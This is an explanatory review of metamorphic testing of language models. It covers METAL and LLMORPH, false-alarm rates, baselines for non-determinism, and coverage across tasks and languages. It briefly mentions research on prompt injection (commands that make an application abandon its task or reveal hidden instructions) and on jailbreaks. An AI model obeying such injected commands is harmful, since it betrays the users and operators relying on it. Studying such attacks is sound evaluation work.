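The rate also depends on what counts as one test. The template's formula requires the answers for all 21 groups to be close to the original answer. Even if each group's answer had only a 0.1 chance of differing too much, independently of the others, the relation would fail on about 89% of questions (1 − 0.9²¹). But the list of 21 separate fairness relations suggests that the program counted each group on its own, in which case a rate of 0.9 means that about 90% of the answers differed. The paper does not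 make clear which count was used.

### Perturbations written by the models

Hyun and colleagues also asked the models to write the perturbations, for example by replacing up to three words per sentence with synonyms. Some results were poor. The AskReddit question about the body became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?"

They rated each source of perturbations with an effectiveness score, which rises with both the failure rate and the quality of the altered text:

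| Model under test | Program code | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

GPT-3.5 did best overall at writing, with an average of 0.27. Ordinary program code was close behind at 0.24 and is much cheaper to run. PaLM averaged 0.19 and Llama 2 averaged 0.18.

PaLM and Llama 2 both scored lowest when they wrote perturbations for themselves. Poor writing does not fully explain PaLM's low score, because its perturbations got the highest score in the table when the program used them on Llama 2. The quality of a text does not depend on which model reads it, so if all three models received the same texts, Llama 2 must have failed on PaLM's perturbations almost four times as often as PaLM did. A tester who has a model test itself may underestimate the model's weaknesses.

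### The effectiveness score

The score is meant to stop a perturbation from ranking highly just because it makes text unreadable:

effectiveness = ASR × perturbation quality

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, illustrate it with two cases:

- A mild perturbation changes 10 of 30 outputs, an ASR of 0.33, and has a quality of 0.87. Its score is 0.33 × 0.87 = 0.29.
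- A perturbation that produces text like "Nohin! All od fr purpe" has an ASR of 0.68 but a quality of 0.11. Its score is 0.68 × 0.11 = 0.07.

By ASR alone, the second perturbation looks twice as effective as the first. The score reverses the order.

The program calculates quality by averaging the similarity of the original and altered sentences, then multiplying by the number of sentences after the change divided by the number before. Hyun and colleagues added a rule that sets the quality to zero if the average similarity is 0.98 or more, to catch cases where a generator had returned the text unchanged.

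The rule also discards some of the most useful tests. Suppose a barely visible typo changes the model's answer on 20% of texts, with a similarity of 0.97 each time. The score is 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.19. If the typo is even harder to see, with a similarity of 0.98, the score is zero, although the failure is more serious.

Long texts make the problem worse. If a perturbation rewrites just one sentence of a 20-sentence article, so heavily that the sentence's similarity falls to 0.6, the average is still (19 × 1 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98, so the quality is zero. This score favours perturbations that spread changes over the whole text. Replacing letters with digits does that, and it had the highest score for toxicity detection, news classification and summarization. The program could avoid the problem by leaving out only pairs of texts that match character for character.

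Averaging ASR and quality separately causes another fault. Suppose a perturbation completely garbles half of the texts (quality 0) and makes good changes to the other half (quality 0.9), and the model changes its answer on all the garbled texts but none of the good ones. The ASR is 0.5 and the average quality is 0.45, so the score is 0.23, although no readable text caused a failure. The 2025 study corrects this by multiplying the two values for each text before averaging, which gives zero here. But it reuses METAL's quality function, so it presumably keeps the 0.98 rule.

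With this score, Hyun and colleagues concluded that character changes work best for classification and word changes for open-ended tasks. The choice of tests may partly explain this, because they had left some character changes, such as deletions, out of the tasks with long texts, expecting little effect. In the 2025 study, Hyun and colleagues searched for good combinations of up to four perturbations on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Changes to how characters look and synonyms chosen to fit the context were the most effective across both models and both tasks, sentiment analysis and summarization.

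### When identical inputs get different answers

Zheng and colleagues note that a chat model can answer the same question differently even when it always chooses the most probable word, because details of the hardware and software can alter the output. METAL counts every difference between the original and perturbed outputs as a violation, so its violations include some differences that the perturbation did not cause.

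A baseline can correct the count. Let v be the share of violations when the program compares the outputs for the original and the perturbed text. Let b be the share when it compares two outputs for the original text, using the same rule. The excess, v − b, is the part that the perturbation adds. If random changes and those due to the perturbation are independent and never cancel out, then v = b + (1 − b)e, where e is the probability that the perturbation changes an answer. Rearranging gives:

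e = (v − b)/(1 − b)

METAL gives an example of 200 violations in 1,000 runs, so v is 0.2. If repeating the original inputs also produces disagreement 12% of the time, about 120 of those violations would have happened without any perturbation. The excess is 80 violations, or 0.08 of all runs, so the corrected rate e is 0.08/0.88, or about 0.09, which is less than half the reported rate.

Such a large correction is realistic for some models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three GPT models on 535 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question twice with the options in the same order, and also in three other orders.

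| Model | Answers that differed, same order | Answers that differed, new order | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 4.2 points |

Only GPT-6 Luna's excess was statistically distinguishable from zero, and even for that model, repetition alone would account for four-fifths of the changed answers. A tester without the baseline would conclude that reordering the options changes one answer in five.

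The baseline must also use the same number of answers as the test. Over all four orders, GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2% of questions. Subtracting the two-answer baseline of 16.8% would give an excess of 17.4 points, about four times the correct figure, because a disagreement is more likely among four answers than between two. Similarly, if a fairness test using METAL's set templates compares the original answer with 21 others, its baseline needs 21 repeated answers to the plain question.

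Hyun and colleagues had most of the data for such a correction. They collected 20 outputs for each original text but used them only to measure non-determinism. They reported the average difference between outputs, but b cannot be calculated from that average. An average difference of 0.3 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.7, so none falls below the limit of 0.6, or that half the pairs are identical and half have a similarity of 0.4, so half fail.

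PaLM's outputs hardly varied except on information retrieval, so its violations on the other tasks need little correction. The correction could be much larger for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Another approach is to repeat the tests that failed. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Counting the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. This identifies persistent failures, but it misses tests that passed the first time by luck. A persistent failure may also still be a false alarm, because a bad perturbation can cause a failure in every run. On average, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms appeared in all ten runs.

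Random variation also can't explain PaLM's result on fairness in question answering. Its repeated answers were almost identical, yet its fairness ASR was around 0.9, similar to the other models'. The added sentence must have changed its answers, though not necessarily because it named a group. Any mention of the person asking may lead a model to address them directly.

Testing this explanation requires a different baseline, in which the prompt changes but the feature of interest does not. *Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrases as this kind of baseline to study how the presentation of a problem affects a model's decisions. Descriptions that reflected particular values changed decisions 21.3 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, while more vivid storytelling had no more effect than a paraphrase. For METAL, the equivalent would be a sentence saying that a person is asking, without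 naming a group. The tester could then compare the answers for each group with the answers to that version.

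## LLMORPH: automated relation tests that users can extend

METAL's templates suit many tasks, but according to *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), its program doesn't let users choose which relations to run or easily add tasks. The paper presents a tool that allows both.

The user gives LLMORPH the name of a model, a list of unlabelled texts, one or more tasks and the relations to test. It has four built-in tasks:

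- **Question answering:** the model answers a question from a passage.
- **Inference:** the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- **Sentiment analysis:** the model gives a number for how positive a text is.
- **Relation extraction:** the model states how two people or things in a text are connected.

### From input to verdict

In one example, Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4o on question answering with the relation that adding random spaces should not change the answer. The passage was "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. LLMORPH made a copy of this input with extra spaces and put each version into the same prompt, with instructions to use only the information given, answer in a short sentence, and write "unknown" if the model could not answer. GPT-4o answered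 "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the copy. Because these answers were not equivalent, LLMORPH recorded a violation.

Cho and colleagues say "unknown" is correct because cirques form glaciers and not the reverse. Glaciers do carve cirques, so "cirque" is a true answer, but the passage doesn't say so and the prompt rules out outside knowledge. The inconsistency is a fault whichever answer is right, but LLMORPH can't identify the right one.

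LLMORPH uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding spaces or appending a random sentence. For harder ones, such as paraphrasing, it prompts a language model, by default the one under test. This default is questionable because, in METAL, the perturbations that PaLM and Llama 2 generated for themselves were the least effective tests of those models.

The comparison depends on the type of output. Labels must match exactly, and numbers may differ by up to 0.1. For free text, a small BERT-based model measures cosine similarity. Two answers count as equivalent at 0.8 or above and as different at 0.4 or below, so a pair with a similarity of 0.6 would violate both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer.

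### The study behind the tool

The same researchers ran a much larger experiment for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and kept 44 that stated relations for testing language software, leaving out those that tested only fairness. They found 191 different relations for 24 tasks in these papers and published the relations in an online catalogue, *MT4NLP*.

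LLMORPH implements 36 of the 191 relations. Cho and colleagues chose relations that METAL had used, that were common in the literature or that seemed to suit several tasks, and added some specific to one task. They also preferred relations that were easy to understand, to avoid programming mistakes. The results may therefore not apply to the other 155.

The LLMORPH evaluation used 1,000 items from a standard dataset for each task and ran about 560,000 tests on three models: a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model. On average, 18% of tests violated the relation, with rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. These rates may be too low, because the models had probably seen the datasets in training and sometimes answered heavily garbled questions suspiciously well.

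Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest rate was for a relation that swaps two entities with a one-way connection, such as parent and child, and expects the opposite answer. One of the lowest was for an inference relation, which requires that if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not say that A contradicts C. This is easy to satisfy because two of the three possible labels are acceptable. Zheng and colleagues describe testers' dilemma of choosing between weak relations, which miss failures, and strong ones, which cause false alarms.

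Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's original answer was correct. The last column below is calculated from their rounded results:

| Task | Tests that violated the relation | Original answer wrong | Share of wrong original answers with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| Inference | 17% | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 28% |
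| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 34% |

The 87% figure is misleading because the researchers accepted only one answer per item in relation extraction, where several can be correct. The inference results are more reliable. In that task, the relation tests flagged only about a fifth of the wrong original answers, since a model that gets a sentence wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way.

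In 11% of all tests, the relation failed although the original answer was correct. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that labelled data would miss, but a tester with labels could catch most of them by applying the original label to the altered text, since most relations require the answer to stay the same. The advantage of relations is that they work on unlabelled text.

### Why 38% of the checked failures were false

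To find out how many violations were real errors, Cho and colleagues drew three at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real and 38% to be false alarms, with the share of false alarms ranging from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in one place and 937 in another, but 967 fits the sampling plan better, since three from each of the 324 combinations would give at most 972.

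The 38% is an average over combinations, so a relation that rarely fails counts as much as one that fails constantly. The share among all of the roughly 99,000 violations could be higher or lower. The three researchers divided the sample among themselves, so apparently only one person judged each case.

The most common cause was a bad perturbation. In one test, a misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", leaving a question few readers could answer. Other perturbations changed the text too little to justify a new answer, even though the relation required one.

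Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the similarity score did not count "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because both answers were correct, as when Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Inference had no false alarms of this kind, because the program only has to check whether two labels match. Terragni notes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed.

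Rerunning the failed tests does not remove the false alarms. Of those from bad perturbations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with at most 11% of those from bad comparisons. If a tester kept only the failures that recurred every time (21% of the real ones and 23% of the false alarms), the share of real failures would be:

(0.62 × 0.21) / (0.62 × 0.21 + 0.38 × 0.23) ≈ 0.60

This is no better than the original 62%, and the tester would have discarded about four-fifths of the real failures.

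Cho and colleagues consider their false-alarm rate comparable to those of earlier relation-based tests. But of the 15 earlier papers they list, only two reported a rate above 38% in any experiment, and both tested translation. One possible reason is that most of the earlier tools served a single task, while LLMORPH reuses relations across several.

Earlier generators also produced many false alarms. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) had people judge test cases from four generators, including CheckList and the BAE attack, and found that 44% were false alarms. In one, the generator changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a negative film review but kept the negative label.

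### Two ways to reduce false alarms

One approach is to filter the altered texts. A similarity score for a whole text barely moves when one word changes, so Huang and colleagues also compare a window of five tokens around each change:

similarity = λ₁ × (lowest window score) + λ₂ × (average window score) + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × (whole-text score)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the windows count. The windows help with words that have several senses. For example, "charged" and "indicted" are synonyms in a courtroom, but not in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". The filter's average precision at detecting changed meaning was 0.69, where 1 would mean it ranked every bad case above every good one. The existing measures scored lower, but a tester using the filter would still keep some bad cases and discard some good ones.

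The other approach is to use only changes that logic guarantees are safe. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false alarm. The premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If a program replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer.

Their method therefore alters a logical formula instead of the words. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is equivalent. If Γ is the original set of premises, Γ′ the altered set and q the conclusion, then:

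Γ ⊨ q if and only if Γ′ ⊨ q

In words, the conclusion follows from the new premises exactly when it followed from the old ones. Zhou and colleagues built 20 types of relation this way and tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of problems. The models gave inconsistent answers, especially when the program replaced meaningful names with abstract symbols or reworded the conclusion.

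A language model has to translate each altered formula back into English and can make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample and reported few false alarms. But the method works only on problems that a tester can write as formulas, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots to do.

### MMT4NL: nine types of change

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) presents MMT4NL, a framework for testing models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its nine test types cover synonyms, names, negation, added words, demographic terms, typos, references to time, rephrasing, and pronoun reference. Together they check robustness, fairness, and whether a model handles the logic of a sentence.

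The researchers applied seven of the perturbation types to 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and seven to 50 yes-or-no questions. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash using prompts with zero, one or several solved examples. They wrote every perturbation by hand except the typos. The models passed 74% to 94% of the sentiment tests, depending on the type of change and the prompt. On the questions they passed 60% to 88%, or 64% to 98% when the prompt included a passage with relevant facts. Solved examples made no clear difference on the questions with a passage. With only 50 items, a pass rate of 84% has a margin of error of about ten points, so most differences between prompts could be due to chance.

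Some of the failures are clear errors. Gemini correctly answered that the US Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but changed its answer when "sclerosis" was misspelled as "scleorsis". GPT-4o answered that an anchovy born in 2020 could not survive until the 25th US census, but gave the opposite answer when the question began with "Considering an anchovy born in 2020".

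Others may be false alarms. Racharak and colleagues suspected gender bias when "The traffic is heavy" changed from negative to neutral after they added "She thinks". But adding those words also turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion, and only a comparison with "He thinks" would isolate gender. Their formula for negation requires the answer to reverse, yet one of their examples changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same. If they scored such questions by the formula, a model would fail for answering correctly. This would matter for the results because negation had the lowest pass rates on the questions for both models. Racharak and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

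### What adding a task involves

LLMORPH stores its tasks in two files written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. One file lists the tasks and the other holds their prompts. To add summarization, a user would write a prompt and edit both files. Adding a relation takes more work because the user must supply code or a prompt for the change and for the comparison, then list the relation in another file.

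After that, someone must decide which relations hold for the new task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a review may rightly raise its sentiment score. Under one of LLMORPH's sentiment relations, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the score stronger. This relation reflects a habit of online writing, and a company that analyses legal documents may not want its model to follow it.

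The catalogue helps with these decisions more for some tasks than for others. It has 32 relations for sentiment analysis but only one for coreference resolution. Language models can generate more, but these also need checking. Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Luu and colleagues in which ChatGPT generated relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong.

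The comparison also has to suit the new task. Cho and colleagues set their thresholds on tasks with short answers, by reading pairs of outputs and choosing values that kept 75% of the real failures. Two good summaries of an article can easily have a similarity below the default of 0.8, so a user who kept it might see nearly every test fail. To find a better value, the user would have to read outputs from the new task.

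The work can be worthwhile over time, because a relation that suits the task can test any number of new texts. Terragni advises developers to start with five to ten relations specific to their system and to track the failure rate whenever they update the model or the prompt. Some false alarms matter less when comparing versions, because they affect both. But if a perturbation changes the correct answer, a better model is more likely to give the new answer, which is counted as a failure, so the model will appear to have become worse. Reading a random sample of 100 reported failures after each major change would give the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points.

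## Which tasks, qualities and languages the methods covered

METAL and LLMORPH reuse their relations on several tasks, whereas researchers designed most of the earlier methods for one kind of task. This table compares the seven cases:

| Case | What changes | What must stay the same | Tasks | Qualities | Languages | Access needed | How testers judge the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | The label | Text classification, entailment | Robustness | English | Confidence scores | Compare labels |
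| AdvGLUE, PromptAttack | Characters, words or whole sentences | The label | Five classification tasks | Robustness | English | Answers only, though building AdvGLUE took scores and weights | Compare with the known label |
| Adversarial SQuAD, GSM-IC | One added sentence | The correct answer | Reading comprehension, school arithmetic | Robustness | English | Answers only, for most versions | Compare with the known answer |
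| PromptRobust, Brittlebench | The instruction or the question | The correct answer | Eight tasks in PromptRobust; multiple choice, arithmetic and programming in Brittlebench | Robustness | English, plus a translation task in PromptRobust | Answers only | Compare with known answers |
| BiasFinder, GenFair | The person described | The label, or the tone of the answer | Sentiment analysis; chat answers | Fairness | English | Answers only | Compare labels, or let a classifier label the tone |
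| METAL | Characters, words, sentences or the user's stated group | The label, or roughly the same answer | Six tasks, three of them open-ended | Robustness, fairness, non-determinism, efficiency | English | Answers and response times | Compare labels, or compare a similarity score with a threshold |
| LLMORPH | Characters, words or sentences, depending on the relation | Usually the answer | Four tasks | Robustness | English | Answers only | Exact match, a small numerical tolerance or a similarity score |

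Five of the seven cases test only robustness, and BiasFinder and GenFair test only fairness. Only METAL covers several qualities. It is also the only one with separate tests for response time and for variation between repeated answers, although the CatAttack study came close by recording how much longer answers became.

The range of tasks grew faster than the range of qualities. TextFooler covered two kinds of task in 2019, and PromptRobust covered eight in 2023. But nearly all the added tasks have a known answer that a program can check, such as a label, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Only METAL and GenFair test long free-text answers. GenFair reduces each answer to a label for its tone, so only METAL compares the content of the answers.

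Most of the later methods also work on commercial chat models that return only text, so testers need less access to the model than they used to.

METAL's lead in coverage depends partly on using its own grid of four qualities and six tasks. It covers 21 of the 24 combinations, while TextFooler covers two (robustness on sentiment and on news topics). PromptRobust also covers two, despite its eight tasks. The grid leaves out entailment, arithmetic, translation and programming, where much of the other work was done, so counting by it makes the other methods look narrower than they were.

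### The ten works behind the charge

Hyun and colleagues cite ten works for their claim that existing methods covered few qualities and tasks and that researchers judged them only by attack success rate. Four of the ten are the kind of method the claim describes, one that alters text without changing the correct answer. For example, GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, and TextFooler swaps words. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changes the solved examples in a prompt but not the question.

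The fourth is *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which can take replacements from typos, the synonym database WordNet, and a map of word meanings built with BERT. To build the map, the researchers collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and recorded how BERT represented the word in each one, so the same word has different neighbours in different contexts. For "experienced", the program offers "encountered" where the word is a verb and "skilled" where it is an adjective. This addresses TextFooler's problem with words that have several senses.

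SemAttack is mainly a white-box attack. It looks for a change e* to the numbers that represent the words, making this sum as small as possible:

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x')

The first term is the size of the change, g falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two. After each step, the program replaces words with the permitted words closest to the changed numbers. Hyun and colleagues describe SemAttack as a method for sentiment analysis, but the SemAttack paper also includes tests on entailment and on two Chinese datasets.

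Two of the ten works study misuse. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) examines commands that make an application abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) study prompts that lead ChatGPT to write toxic text, and propose two defences. In both cases the attacker wants the output to change, so there is no correct answer that has to stay the same.

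Another of the ten is a way to train models. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, introduced ALUM, which adds a second term to the usual training error:

error(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of difference(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text, y is the correct answer and δ is a tiny change to those numbers. The second term penalises the model if a tiny change can move its output far, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The method produces no altered text that anyone could read or reuse as a test. It is meant to improve models, and it raised BERT's F1 score on SQuAD from 88.5 to 90.8, while ordinary training for about the same time reached 89.6.

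The other three works don't propose attacks either. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* tested existing models on existing test sets. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) wrote a survey of the safety and trustworthiness of language models. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, gave language models the same instructions as human raters and compared the ratings. Hyun and colleagues describe this paper as proposing a synonym substitution attack. They may have confused it with the same two researchers' 2022 paper, which criticised such attacks.

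The ten works also differ in their tasks and measures:

| Work | Tasks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (GSM-IC) | School arithmetic, questions about football reports | Accuracy over all versions, share of problems solved in every version, and both relative to accuracy on the originals |
| Jin and colleagues (TextFooler) | Text classification, entailment | Accuracy before and after, words changed, similarity, queries, three kinds of human judgement |
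| Wang and colleagues (SemAttack) | Sentiment, entailment, Chinese text classification | Attack success rate, words changed, human evaluation |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Text classification | Mainly attack success rate |
| Perez and Ribeiro | Applications built on GPT-3 | Attack success rate |
| Liu, Xiao and colleagues | Toxic text from ChatGPT | Success of the prompts, performance of the defences |
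| Liu and colleagues (ALUM) | Entailment, reading comprehension, finding names in biomedical text, and others | Accuracy, F1 |
| *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* | AdvGLUE and ANLI, translation, product reviews, medical diagnosis | Attack success rate, translation scores, F1 |
| Chiang and Lee | Rating stories and adversarial texts | Comparison of model and human ratings |
| Huang, Ruan and colleagues | None (a survey) | None |

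The complaint about attack success rate is wrong for at least seven of the ten. It roughly fits Perez and Ribeiro's work and the work on adversarial demonstrations.

Shi and colleagues didn't use the measure. One of theirs divides accuracy on the altered problems by accuracy on the originals so that, unlike simpler counts, it doesn't penalize a prompting method for problems the method couldn't solve in their original form. With one solved example in the prompt, the model kept 76.2% of its original accuracy. With "Let's think step by step" and no example, it lost fewer percentage points but kept only 65.9%.

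Hyun and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to combine attack success with the quality of the altered text. But Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov had done something similar in 2022 with their real attack success rate, which relied on human annotators. METAL uses an automatic score instead of annotators, which makes it much cheaper but less reliable.

The complaint about qualities is much better supported. All four works that alter text around a fixed answer test only robustness. The complaint about tasks is also mostly right, since three of the four use only tasks that have a fixed set of labels. Shi and colleagues tested on DROP, a set of questions about long passages, as well as on arithmetic, but they did not add sentences to DROP because its passages already contain plenty of irrelevant detail. They tested only their remedy there, the instruction to ignore irrelevant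 information, which raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model and prompting method.

Hyun and colleagues claim that each generator makes one specific type of change. That is a fair description of TextFooler and GSM-IC, but not of SemAttack, which can mix typos, dictionary synonyms and context-based replacements in a single search.

The ten works also leave out the strongest counterexample, HELM, a large evaluation project that Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. HELM measured accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency, among other qualities, on a wide range of tasks. Hyun and colleagues discuss it separately and exclude it because, they write, it does not provide an executable framework. But HELM's developers had released a toolkit for running its tests. An important difference is that METAL's relations work on unlabelled text, while HELM relies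 on existing benchmarks. A more accurate charge would be that few methods before 2023 could test several qualities without labelled data.

### Has coverage widened since 2023?

The best evidence is the May 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues. Of its 93 studies, 70 use metamorphic testing on language models or on software built with them. The survey discusses these applications under five headings, and counting the studies named under each gives a rough picture of where the work has gone:

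| Heading | Studies named |
|---|---|
| Code generation and repair | 18 |
| Robustness and consistency | 17 |
| Dialogue systems and agents | 15 |
| Fairness and bias | 13 |
| Factual hallucination | 10 |

These numbers can't be added up because the survey places some studies under several headings. METAL, for example, counts towards both robustness and fairness. Two of the headings are kinds of software rather than qualities. Still, tests of fairness are no longer rare, and the survey includes factual hallucination, meaning false statements that sound plausible, which METAL did not cover.

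Tests for hallucination assume that a model which has invented a fact will probably contradict itself when the tester rewords the question. MetaRAG, one of the systems in the survey, applies a related idea to models that answer from retrieved documents. It splits an answer into single claims, writes a synonymous and an opposite version of each, and checks both against the documents, which should support the synonymous version but not the opposite one. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can pass tests that rely on self-contradiction by repeating the same false claim under every wording.

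Non-determinism and efficiency have no heading of their own, but both appear in work on agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. ReliabilityBench runs an agent repeatedly on the same task, alters the task, and simulates faults in the surrounding software. It compares final states, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, so two runs can differ in every word and still count as equal. AgentAssay allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when repeated runs don't settle whether the agent passed. NoD-DGMT reports a failure if an agent finds a more efficient route in an altered scenario than in the original, because this shows that the original plan was wasteful even though it worked.

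This is much wider than the field Hyun and colleagues described. But Zheng and colleagues also report that most studies still test single prompts or isolated outputs, while real applications increasingly combine several steps and tools. They looked for research that uses metamorphic testing, so their survey covers little adversarial work that doesn't use the term.

Coverage has not widened everywhere. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of models that complete, repair or analyse computer programs. A typical test changes a program without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. All 45 studies tested robustness, and none tested fairness or any other quality. However, the researchers set out to review how metamorphic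 testing is used to assess robustness, so a study of fairness in code models might not have met their criteria. They regard the method's wider potential as underexplored and encourage work on fairness, hallucination and explainability.

Zheng and colleagues cite a study which found that many publicly shared code transformations accidentally change what the program does. This happens even though programs should be easier to alter safely than ordinary sentences, since a computer can run both versions and compare the results.

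Tests also differ in how many kinds of change they cover within one quality. *Brittlebench* compares itself with 11 earlier works on sensitivity to prompts, sorted by whether they alter words, the prompt's layout, the instruction, the phrasing or features specific to a task. None of the 11 covers all five, and only one, the 2021 toolkit TextFlint, has changes specific to a task. The comparison marks Brittlebench as covering all five, but it may understate what the other works cover. Several of the attacks in PromptBench misspell or replace words, yet the comparison credits it only with altering instructions, presumably because those words are in the instruction. All five categories concern robustness, so a benchmark could cover every one without testing fairness.

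After 2023, much of the research on attacking language models turned to jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce content it should refuse. METAL already cites several 2023 papers on jailbreaks. An increase in papers with "adversarial" in the title therefore doesn't necessarily mean more tests of typos, rewording or unequal treatment.

Developers report the results of some fairness tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The 2025 cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two commercial models in Brittlebench, both include results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A model that picks one of the people anyway may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ scores answers against a key, while BiasFinder only checks whether the output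 changes with the person. A model could do well on BBQ and still respond differently to a job application when the name changes.

### Languages other than English

The seven cases are almost entirely in English. Even the PromptRobust instructions that began in other languages reached the models in English translation.

Wang and colleagues argue that most attacks do not carry over to other languages, because languages differ in structure and many lack the resources that the attacks need. For example, a typo generator that chooses from 26 letters in English would have to choose from thousands of characters in Chinese, and trying them all is too slow. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a program that swaps words must first identify where each word begins and ends.

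To create Chinese typos, the program considers only two kinds of replacement for each character: common characters that look similar, from a list of more than 9,000, and at most five characters that have the same pronunciation. In one news headline about overseas students, it replaced one character of the word for "what" with another that sounds the same. Chinese readers would recognise this as a common typo, but a BERT model changed the headline's topic label from education to entertainment.

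SemAttack maps word meanings without a dictionary, using only a BERT model and example sentences in the language. Wang and colleagues conclude that it can be extended to languages with few resources. That is plausible but untested, because they tried only English and Chinese, which both have plenty of text and models. A language with little text online may have no good BERT model and too few sentences to show a word's different senses.

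Other studies have gone beyond English one language at a time. MTTM covered Chinese as well as English. Vasconcelos and Canedo tested fairness in Brazilian Portuguese, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* used French text, and the maths problems in *DAGGER* are in Bengali. Zheng and colleagues also cite a study that tested Chinese models in eight industrial settings and MTF, a toolkit with paraphrasing rules written for Japanese. In MTF's validation study, the quality of the altered texts and of the output comparisons varied substantially between languages. A false-alarm rate measured in English is therefore a poor guide to the rate in Japanese, and testers need to repeat the sample check in each language they add.

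Most of these studies test one language, or use different texts in each, so their results can't be used to compare a model's robustness across languages. A fair comparison would need the same items in every language and perturbations of similar severity, but it isn't obvious how to match severity across languages. One wrong letter in a long English word usually leaves the word readable, while one wrong character can replace half of a two-character Chinese word.

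According to Zheng and colleagues, the review by Asgari and colleagues found that tests of code models also focus on a few programming languages, namely Java, Python and C or C++. Asgari and colleagues recommend adding widely used languages such as JavaScript, C#, PHP and Go, and reporting robustness separately for each language.

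## Why the methods were hard to extend

Hyun and colleagues thought that earlier methods were hard to extend because each made only one type of change to a text. But the change is only one part of an attack, and often the easiest to replace. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide every attack into four parts:

- The **goal function** decides whether an attack has succeeded and scores how close each altered text has come. TextFooler's goal is a wrong label, and the score rises as the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
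- The **constraints** decide which altered texts are valid. TextFooler's include a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one.
- The **transformation** produces the possible changes. In TextFooler, these are the nearest neighbours of each word in an embedding.
- The **search method** decides which changes to try and in what order. TextFooler ranks the words by importance and works down the list.

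Researchers published each attack as a separate program. Morris and colleagues later rebuilt 16 of them from shared parts, which showed how much the attacks had in common. Eight of the 16, including TextFooler, rank words by importance, and six take replacements from the same embedding. Thirteen aim to make the model output a wrong label, and only two have a goal suited to generated text.

With the parts separated, a researcher can replace one and keep the other three. Morris and colleagues write that using TextFooler on a translation model requires only a new goal function. Their toolkit includes two goal functions that work on any generated text. For one, the goal is an output that shares no words with the original output. For the other, it is the lowest possible BLEU score, which measures the overlap between the two outputs.

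### Better searches or looser limits?

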